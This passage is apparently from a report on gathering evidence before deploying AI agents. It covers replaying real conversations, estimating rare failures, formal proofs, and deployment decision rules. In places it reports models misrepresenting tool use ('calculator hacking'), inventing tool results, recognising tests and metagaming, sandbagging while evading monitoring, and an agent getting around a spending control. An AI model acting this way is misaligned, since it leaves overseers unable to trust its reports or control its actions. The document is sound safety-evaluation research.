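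The method also assumes that future requests will be of the same kind as the tested ones and that users do not adapt. A thief who notices that a certain wording nearly works will refine it, so the next attempt is not a random draw from the same population. Jones and colleagues left such changes to later work, and they made no predictions for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test. A year of the invented service would involve a million times as many requests as a test of 1,000.

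### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation takes test requests from real use to make them as realistic as possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at OpenAI.

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
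3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That share is the predicted rate.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the predictions.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

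When one model replaces another, a developer first wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a direction.

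Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others and mostly stay so from one model to the next, so almost any sensible prediction will correlate well. With the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and about 0.87 for a prediction of no change from GPT-5.2.

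Williams and colleagues used this "no change" assumption as their main baseline, and the simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but not on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. The simulation is still worth running, because the "no change" assumption fails when rates change, which is when a gate matters most. But the simulation's predictions also contain errors, so a small predicted change may not be real.

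### A 21-fold error and its cause

The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the prediction. The "no change" prediction of 11.0 was closer, at about a third of the actual rate.

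Williams and colleagues found the cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages matched the real conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The main suspected cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

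That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. The invented operator could run the same check on any version already in service. If a replay of that version does not reproduce its real failure rate, the operator has no reason to trust a replay of the next version.

What users asked still affected how often models misbehaved. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, and an operator should also expect a prediction to become less accurate over time.

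OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times that. It presents the method as a way to supplement adversarial testing, not replace it.

### The rarest failure that a replay can find

Replaying conversations is still a form of sampling, so it can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour had to occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000, for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least 10 times among about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds.

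The invented service has a limit of 1 in 10 million, almost 300 times lower. To find a new kind of failure at that rate by the same rule, the operator would have to replay about 200 million conversations. That is more than the 30 million clean tests needed for the zero-failure bound, because under this rule the operator must see the failure ten times.

The 700,000 conversations also date from after the release of GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 from GPT-5.2, the model before it, for which the same rule gives a limit of about 1 in 10,000. For misbehaviour already on the list, OpenAI gives a lower limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages.

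There is little evidence yet on whether the audit is as accurate as the calculation assumes. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show that behaviour, but Williams and colleagues established this only after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Agents that use tools

An operator can replay a chatbot's reply on its own, but an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so a replay must also supply those results. The operator cannot let an untested agent make real payments to find out whether it makes forbidden ones. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. To make its answers realistic, they gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

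The sessions came from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of that material, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions.

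The closest published case to the invented service comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests agents that handle customers' card problems. Language models play both the customers and the bank's systems, so a test conversation can run for many turns without involving a real account. Staff state in advance what a new version must achieve in simulation, and only versions that achieve it go on to a trial with real customers.

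Simulated and real scores correlated closely across four versions already in service, but a correlation across only four versions can easily arise by chance. In a later live trial, a model chosen using more than 16,000 simulated conversations raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points. Alcobaça and colleagues needed the simulation only to rank versions, and say it does not have to reproduce real rates exactly. Their comparison with real scores used 250 simulated conversations per version, which is too few to reveal rare failures. Even if none of the 250 failed, the true failure rate could be above 1%.

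The invented service is new, so there are no conversations with an earlier agent to replay. The operator could use invented customers or public data instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. Outside auditors could therefore roughly check a chatbot without the developer's private data. For refunds, the operator would do better to replay requests that customers have sent to its human staff, although people may write differently to a machine.

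### Models that recognise tests

A test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 can tell the difference by showing it finished sessions and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

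| Source of the sessions | Judged to be an evaluation | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use |
| Conventional tests of ability and alignment | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests contained obvious cues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a standard file name. Simulated conversations lack these cues because real people wrote everything up to the last reply. This is the method's most useful property for a deployment gate, because a replay that the agent cannot tell from real work, unlike a test it recognises, could lower the operator's 10% suspicion that the agent behaves well only when tested.

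The result for GPT-5.2 may not hold for stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as part of its safety evidence. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

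Apollo's warning was about its own tests, not OpenAI's simulation, which used real tasks. But a developer still has to measure again, for each new model, how often it recognizes that it is being tested, both in the simulation and in the tests. Getting half as many flags as an older model doesn't show that the remaining number is acceptable.

Predictions can also be wrong because graders can detect some of the 20 misbehaviours only by reading the model's reasoning, for example when the model presents as fact something it has just described there as false. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught when instructed to evade monitoring. If a new model hides more than the old one did, the predicted rate of misbehaviour falls even when behaviour stays the same. For the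 invented agent, the operator should grade payments and data transfers, which leave a record, rather than rely on what the agent writes about them.

### Reaching severe failures in steps

Some failures are too rare to appear in any replay. For such cases, engineers who study the collapse of bridges and dams use subset simulation, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models under the name RareTrap.

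Researchers studied replies that are far too long, which waste computing power. In one run, they wanted to estimate the probability that an NVIDIA model would produce at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) in reply to a random prompt.

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 637 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 637 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of these replies had at least 1,267 tokens.
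3. They repeated the procedure from those 100 prompts, now rejecting anything below 1,267 tokens. This time 93% of the replies reached 20,000.

The probability of the severe event is the product of the three shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093

Each factor is large enough to measure with about 1,000 prompts. The full estimate took 2,800 replies because the kept prompts did not need rerunning. With six steps of one-tenth and a final share of one-tenth, the same procedure would produce an estimate of 1 in 10 million after about 6,400 replies, compared with 30 million tests without a failure.

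The saving is real, but the estimates don't show how often a model will fail in use. A program made each prompt by matching random numbers to the nearest entries in a small model's vocabulary, which produced 40-token strings unlike anything a customer would write. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts with a different small model, the estimated probability of failure changed by as much as a factor of 100. They say the figures should be used to compare models under identical conditions, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence." They checked the estimates against direct sampling in only four cases, all with failures common enough to count, and don't claim accuracy for much rarer failures.

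The method also needs failures that vary in severity, as when a reply is slightly or far too long. A payment is either forbidden or not, so there may be no degrees to measure. The operator could build a scale from partial failures, such as the number of identity checks that the agent skips before it pays, but that would help only with failures that develop gradually. The earlier fault, in which refunds go to a customer's old account, would give no warning because the agent does everything else correctly.

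Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a model misbehaves, even if they have no scale for scoring its replies. They alter the model so that it misbehaves often, for example by adding an instruction, and weight each bad reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model misbehaves in 20% of replies and the average weight of those replies is 1 in 20,000, the original model's rate is 0.2 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The estimate will be too low if the original model misbehaves in ways that the altered one never does.

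*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the failures found by current methods match those a model produces by itself. It used one billion replies from a small model to establish the true rate and variety of each behaviour, and set 21 tasks with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method matched the real failures well while using little compute. Giving the model extra instructions took little compute, but the bad replies differed from those it would have given without them, and more compute barely helped. Training the model on its own real failures worked better, but it overtook the methods that used little compute only after about a million replies. By then, ordinary sampling would already have found about ten cases of a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The methods that matched the real failures more closely also estimated the rate better, so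 progress on one problem should help with the other.

### What each prediction can support at a gate

None of these methods can show that the invented agent meets a limit of 1 in 10 million. They can still change the decision, mostly by giving reasons not to deploy it.

A replay of customers' requests is the best evidence about ordinary failures. If it predicts 1 forbidden payment in 50,000 tasks, that is 200 times the agent's limit, too large an excess for any plausible error in the method to explain. If the replay finds none, the operator learns only that the rate is probably below what the replay could detect. Comparing two versions is easier than estimating either one's failure rate, so a replay can also justify rejecting an update that makes some kind of failure several times more common.

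Extrapolation is useful when a replay produces no forbidden payments. It can show that some requests came close to causing one, and a rising line is a good reason to delay release while engineers examine them. A flat line is weaker evidence, because a third of the predictions were too low. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurement after release, on real requests, to detect when the highest chances of failure are approaching a dangerous level.

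RareTrap and importance sampling belong earlier, in development. They give engineers examples of severe failures to study, and they let a developer check whether a repair has made a failure rarer on the same set of prompts. An operator should not use the probabilities from these methods to calculate expected incidents unless the prompts came from real use.

To close the remaining gap to 1 in 10 million, the operator needs either the long test or controls whose effect it can establish another way.

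### Recording and scoring predictions

A prediction made before release has an advantage over most safety evidence because the operator can soon check it against what the system does in use. If a hypothetical service handled about 2.7 million tasks a day and its operator predicted 1 forbidden action in 10 million tasks, the operator should see about 3 in the first ten days. If the true rate were ten times higher, it would see about 27, provided its monitoring catches them. This is a reason to start with a limited number of customers and compare the count with the prediction before adding more.

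The comparison is informative only if the operator cannot adjust the prediction after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions with a public archive on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found a mistake in each of the two baselines, and both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison. The table shows the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

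| Version of the predictions | Against "no change" | Against OpenAI's usual test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 64% | 13% |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 20% | 0.6% |
| After correcting the mistakes | 66% | 4.7% |

The middle row alone makes the method look much better than the first row alone does. Readers can judge for themselves because the team registered both sets of predictions and reported the two corrections, even though the corrections weakened its case. Without that record, a company could make several predictions and later publish only the one that came closest.

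The company should also fix the scoring rule in advance. Williams and colleagues used

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the predicted rate, N is the number of replies checked after release, and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better, and a forecaster can expect the best score only by giving an honest estimate, so there is nothing to gain from shading the number.

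The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's prediction for invented facts was only 2.5 times too low, but this added more to the total penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because invented facts occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies. A prediction for extremist content that was more than three times too low hardly affected the total. An operator that cares most about rare, serious failures should score each kind of failure separately and report the ratio of actual to predicted rates next to the overall score.

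The operator can use past scores to set a safety margin for the next decision. Suppose the operator has made 20 predictions, and in the worst of them the true failure rate was 21 times the predicted one. If the next prediction is of the same kind, there is about a 5% chance that it will be a worse underestimate than any of the 20. The operator could therefore multiply each new prediction by 21 before comparing it with the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, the predicted rate would have to be below 1 in 210 million. The margin would shrink as the predictions improved. It would not be valid for a new kind of task, or for failures much rarer than any the operator had predicted and then counted.

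## What can be proved about a system's behaviour

Tests and predictions show the invented operator how its agent behaves on a sample of tasks. A formal proof covers every case it describes, including those nobody thought to test. To write one, someone has to state mathematically what must never happen and how the system works.

### What a proof needs

Formal verification needs a specification, a model and a checker. The specification states the property to prove. The model describes the system and its surroundings, such as the processor that runs a program. The checker is a program that confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

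Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026) applied this to the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. An AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance. A processor model described what each instruction does on AArch64, a common type of processor. Other agents then wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, and the checker in the proof language Lean accepted only proofs that matched the approved specification. A sceptic needs to read only the 26,000 or so lines that contain the specification and the processor model. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

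Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for experts to verify. Tests lack this safeguard because they rely on a grader that may miss failures.

But a checker cannot determine whether the specification describes what people want. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. Yet in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Its requirements specified this response, so a proof that the software met them would not have prevented either crash.

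### Proofs about neural networks

The standard example of a verified neural network is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes in the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speed of both aircraft. It scores five options: do nothing, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

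In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance that hold for every input in a stated range. For example, they proved that the network never advises doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For another property, they found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice. Either result helps in deciding whether to deploy, because engineers get a guarantee or an exact example of the fault.

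The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one outputs zero if its input is negative (off) and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive (on). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, a computer can quickly solve the linear equations and inequalities that remain. But 300 neurons have 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, so a tool has to rule out huge numbers of them at a time.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles that no known method solves quickly in every case. One such puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies a long list of clauses like "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to compute

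1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. For "not A", the formula uses 1 − a. A network that adds up the results for 50 clauses can output 50 only if they all hold. If a few more neurons keep the inputs at 0 or 1, proving that the network never outputs 50 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A tool that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

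Tools such as α,β-CROWN have verified properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. They calculate quick bounds and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Levy and Perl conclude that exact methods are impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, but this is too pessimistic for some properties, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and many real ones are easier.

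Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so bounding the terms separately shows only that the output is at most 2. A verification tool can then tighten the bound by splitting the range at zero. The second term is zero when x ≥ 0 and the first is zero when x ≤ 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves that it never exceeds 1.5.

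For large classifiers, these tools typically prove only that no tiny change to one particular picture alters its label. Calculating exactly how often a network fails is harder than determining whether it can fail at all. Levy and Perl report that an exact count took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. A statistical estimate took less than 16 minutes.

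The hypothetical refund agent poses a different problem, which faster tools would not solve. ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, and an engineer can write "never advise doing nothing" as a comparison between scores. A refund request is free text, and nobody has a formula for whether a customer deserves the money. Exact methods also require the network's weights, which an operator that rents another company's model does not have.

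### Proofs about the software around a model

It is easier for the operator to prove things about the ordinary software that carries out the agent's actions. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most companies. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

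Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

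The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of 239 such tests into specifications. Each specification stated that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. Claude also found and patched bugs.

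The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proofs show that the code does everything its specification requires, while Anthropic's show only that a program does not crash. A library could be proved not to crash and still return the wrong answer every time. Anthropic's proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor, and they rely on a simplified description of Linux. An operator that runs the same library on an ordinary x86 server would need another proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of a common type running under Linux.

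Both projects worked on the finished machine code, so they did not have to trust the compiler that produced it. This can matter in practice. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in liblzma, a widely used compression library. An attacker had hidden it in the files used to build the library, where people reading the main source code would not see it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) have since proved that parts of the library's source code are free of memory errors, under stated conditions. They also found a fault in how it handles empty input. Because their proof is about source code, it cannot exclude a backdoor added later, when the library is built.

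In that project, AI agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case with less human control, in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean. This led to 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, praise this as a way to find bugs, but they say it does not show that the code is correct, because the proofs apply to the AI's own model and specification of the code. If either is wrong, the checker will still accept the proof.

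### What a proof can settle at the gate

Even if engineers prove that the hypothetical operator's spending program never makes a payment over $100, the agent could still send $500 as five payments of $100. A better specification would also limit the daily total for each customer and allow payments only to an account registered to that customer.

These rules are useful only if the agent has no other way to pay. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed a proof in August that seL4 on AArch64 processors prevents one application from learning another's information without authorisation. An earlier proof covers unauthorised changes. If the operator kept the bank password in a separate compartment of such a system, the agent could not read it, however capable it was. This guarantee depends on a published list of assumptions and on the operator granting the right permissions.

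| Aim | What a proof can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No excessive refunds | No payment or daily total exceeds its limit | Whether the customer was owed the money |
| No break-in through a customer's file | The program that reads the file never writes outside its own memory | Whether the file is a forgery |
| No theft of the bank password | The agent's compartment cannot read it | Whether an employee gives it away |
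| No harmful answers | Every answer goes through a filter before the customer sees it | Whether the filter recognises harm |

The main gap, shown in the last row, is that a proof can establish that a check takes place but not whether an answer is harmful. A person or another model still has to judge that, and the operator has to measure the judge's error rate.

A proof about the spending program would also leave part of the operator's risk model uncertain. In the event tree, the operator assumed that the program stops 95% of wrong payments. A proof can show that the program stops every payment that breaks a rule, but the 95% also depends on what share of the agent's wrong payments break one. If an update to the agent led to fewer oversized refunds and more refunds to the wrong registered account, the program would stop a smaller share of wrong payments, even though the proof would still be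 valid.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend proofs from programs to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model would describe how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then certify that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and outsiders could inspect the certificate. The guarantee could be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a stated harm is below 1 in a million. For the invented agent, the world model would have to cover the customers, the banks and the people who try to defraud them, as well as the spending program.

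One objection is that nobody has an accurate mathematical model of how such people behave, and any model may omit a fraudster's new trick. Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then covers the whole range, and the operator can halt the system if events fall outside it. This works best when the range is narrow, because if the model allowed for every conceivable fraud, only an agent that never paid refunds could be proved safe.

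Another objection is that the specification has to define "harm", which is very hard to do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, concedes with Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". The usual reply is to begin with harms that people can define, such as unauthorised payments, and leave the rest to other safeguards. That is reasonable, but a guarantee against particular harms does not guarantee that the system is safe.

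Since 2024, AI has made writing proofs much less work, which removes one practical obstacle to the proposal. But the work involved was never the main reason to doubt the proposal, and reducing it does little to produce an accurate model of customers and fraudsters.

### A predictor used as a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues propose a different approach, in which an AI system called the Predictor, rather than a fixed world model, estimates the risk. Developers would train the Predictor to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence. It would be "disinterested" in the sense that developers would never reward it for what its predictions cause to happen.

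People first define a harmful event, such as a large theft of customers' money. Before the system releases an output, the Predictor estimates the probability of that event if the system releases the output (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀). The guardrail compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

increase in risk = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

It withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold α. For example, if releasing an output would raise the probability from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the increase is 0.69 (the natural log of 2). A threshold of 0.5 would block the output and a threshold of 1 would allow it.

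The scale measures relative risk. A rise from 10% to about 18% also counts as an increase of 0.69, although it adds roughly 80,000 times as much probability. An operator with an absolute limit, such as 0.01 expected incidents, would need another rule for cases where the risk is already high.

Many small increases can also add up, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate threshold, A_safe, for the whole deployment. Suppose the hypothetical operator will let the agent at most double the odds of the harmful event over a year, and the increases add. With a billion tasks, each could then add only about 0.0000000007 on average. A 0.1% error in the Predictor's estimate of the odds would be more than a million times larger. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to divide the total among individual outputs.

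Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would push the total risk above A_safe even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined using a huge collection of untrained Predictors with random settings, sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C limits how many times larger training can make that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in a million. The proof is short because the overall chance is an average over the groups, and no group's share after training can exceed C × R.

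The theorem is therefore only as convincing as the case that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 in 100 Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

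They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example shows that the argument is weakest in its estimate of R. A Predictor that did not recognise gradual manipulation as harmful could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors might be closer to 1 in 100. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among many trained copies. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

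C should be small, the argument goes, because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training has no reason to favour dangerous Predictors. For this to apply to a real model, several conditions would have to hold:

- Developers trained it on data that separates established facts from claims that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues describe what this sorting must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.
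- Developers never rewarded it for real-world results, or chose a version because of what happened after release.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- Withholding an output is the safe choice. For refunds this is mostly true, though a customer whose refund is wrongly withheld also suffers.
- An ideal Predictor, using all the available evidence, would itself keep the total risk below A_safe.

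The leading language models do not meet these conditions, since developers train them to imitate human text and then reward them for results. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the invented agent, or about a present-day language model that checks its payments. It also measures danger by what the evidence implies, so it does not cover hazards that the evidence does not reveal. It does not cover misuse by people or deliberately deceptive inputs either.

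The operator can still use the design without the guarantee. A separate model could estimate the risk of each payment and block the payment if that risk is above a threshold. The operator would then have to plant some bad payments and measure how many the model catches, as it does for its human reviewer.

### Independent confirmation without a proof

Outsiders can check a proof without trusting the people who wrote it by rerunning the checker, reading the specification, and confirming that the verified program is the one in service. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic invited independent verification and is publishing selected materials from its project, including some of the proofs and the specifications that Claude could not prove. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on how to specify a program's environment, already uses the public proofs.

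Most claims about an AI agent have no proof to check, so an outside evaluator has to repeat the measurements behind them. Which claims the evaluator can confirm depends on their access to the system.

| Claim | What the evaluator reruns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's failure rate is below a limit | Tests under the stated operating conditions | The same version of the agent, with its tools, permissions and settings |
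| A small network has a stated property | The verification tool | The network's weights |
| A replay predicts how the agent will behave | The replay | Real past conversations, or public ones for a rougher check |
| The agent caused few incidents in service | The count of incidents | Records of payments, complaints and corrections |

To repeat the test behind Levy and Perl's proposed certificate, an evaluator must be able to send inputs to the system and see its confidence scores, but does not need its weights.

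A claim of a very low failure rate is much easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose the invented operator reports 30 million clean tests and claims a failure rate below 1 in 10 million, and an outside evaluator can run only 100,000 tests. If none fails, the evaluator has shown only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 33,000. But if the operator's claim were true, the chance of even one failure in those tests would be at most 1%, so a single failure would be strong evidence against it. A small outside test is therefore worth running, even though it can't replace the large one.

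The evaluator should rerun some of the operator's tests to check whether the operator reported its results accurately, and write new ones to check whether the agent does equally well on tasks its developer could not have trained it on. If the same grader scored both sets, any mistakes it makes would affect both, so the evaluator also needs the full records of what the agent did, and should have people label a sample of them without seeing the grader's verdicts.

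## Turning the evidence into a decision

An operator can have test results, predictions, proofs and an outsider's checks and still not know whether to deploy its agent, because some findings will be good, some bad and some missing. A decision rule turns these findings into yes, no or not yet, and two sensible-looking rules can give opposite answers from the same findings.

### Weighted scores and minimum standards

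A common rule is to score each criterion, weight the scores by importance and add them up. Suppose the hypothetical operator requires a total of at least 7.5 out of 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles ordinary refunds correctly | 30% | 9.5 |
| It decides the same way when a customer rewords a request | 20% | 9 |
| Staff can halt it quickly | 20% | 9 |
| It keeps complete records | 15% | 10 |
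| It cannot get around the spending program | 15% | 0 |

The agent passes with an overall score of 7.95, despite a zero on one criterion. It got the zero because testers found a way for it to pay customers without using the spending program, which the operator was relying on to stop 95% of wrong payments. Without the program, serious incidents could be 20 times as common. Complete records don't prevent those incidents, but the agent's score for them helps offset the zero. If the operator required at least 7 on every criterion, the agent would fail.

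*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar fault in sample code that Amazon Web Services published for ranking AI projects. An invented project with the highest possible risk, 25 out of 25, received a composite score of 4.4 and the verdict "CONDITIONAL GO". The code rejects a project only if it fails three conditions together. Under the rule in the documentation, failing any one of them is enough, so the same project gets "NO GO".

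Minimum standards can exclude a good system through bad luck. If a system truly meets 20 standards and has a 95% chance of passing each test, it will pass all 20 only 36% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Larger tests and a shorter list of standards both reduce this problem. The operator should set minimum standards only for criteria on which failure would be unacceptable whatever the other results. It can then use a weighted score to choose among the systems that meet them all.

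### Why "not yet" has to be a separate answer

If a gate allows only a pass or a fail, a claim that nobody has tested properly has to count as one or the other. Counting it as a pass rewards the operator for testing less, while counting it as a fail may lead engineers to spend months looking for a fault that does not exist when the agent only needed a longer test.

For the invented agent's limit of 1 in 10 million, the three answers could look like this, with 95% confidence at each end of a range:

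| Test result | Failure rates that fit the result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million tests, no failures | Below 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| 10 million tests, no failures | Below 1 in 3.3 million | Not yet, but 20 million more clean tests would be enough |
| 10 million tests, 5 failures | Between 1 in 5.1 million and 1 in 950,000 | No |

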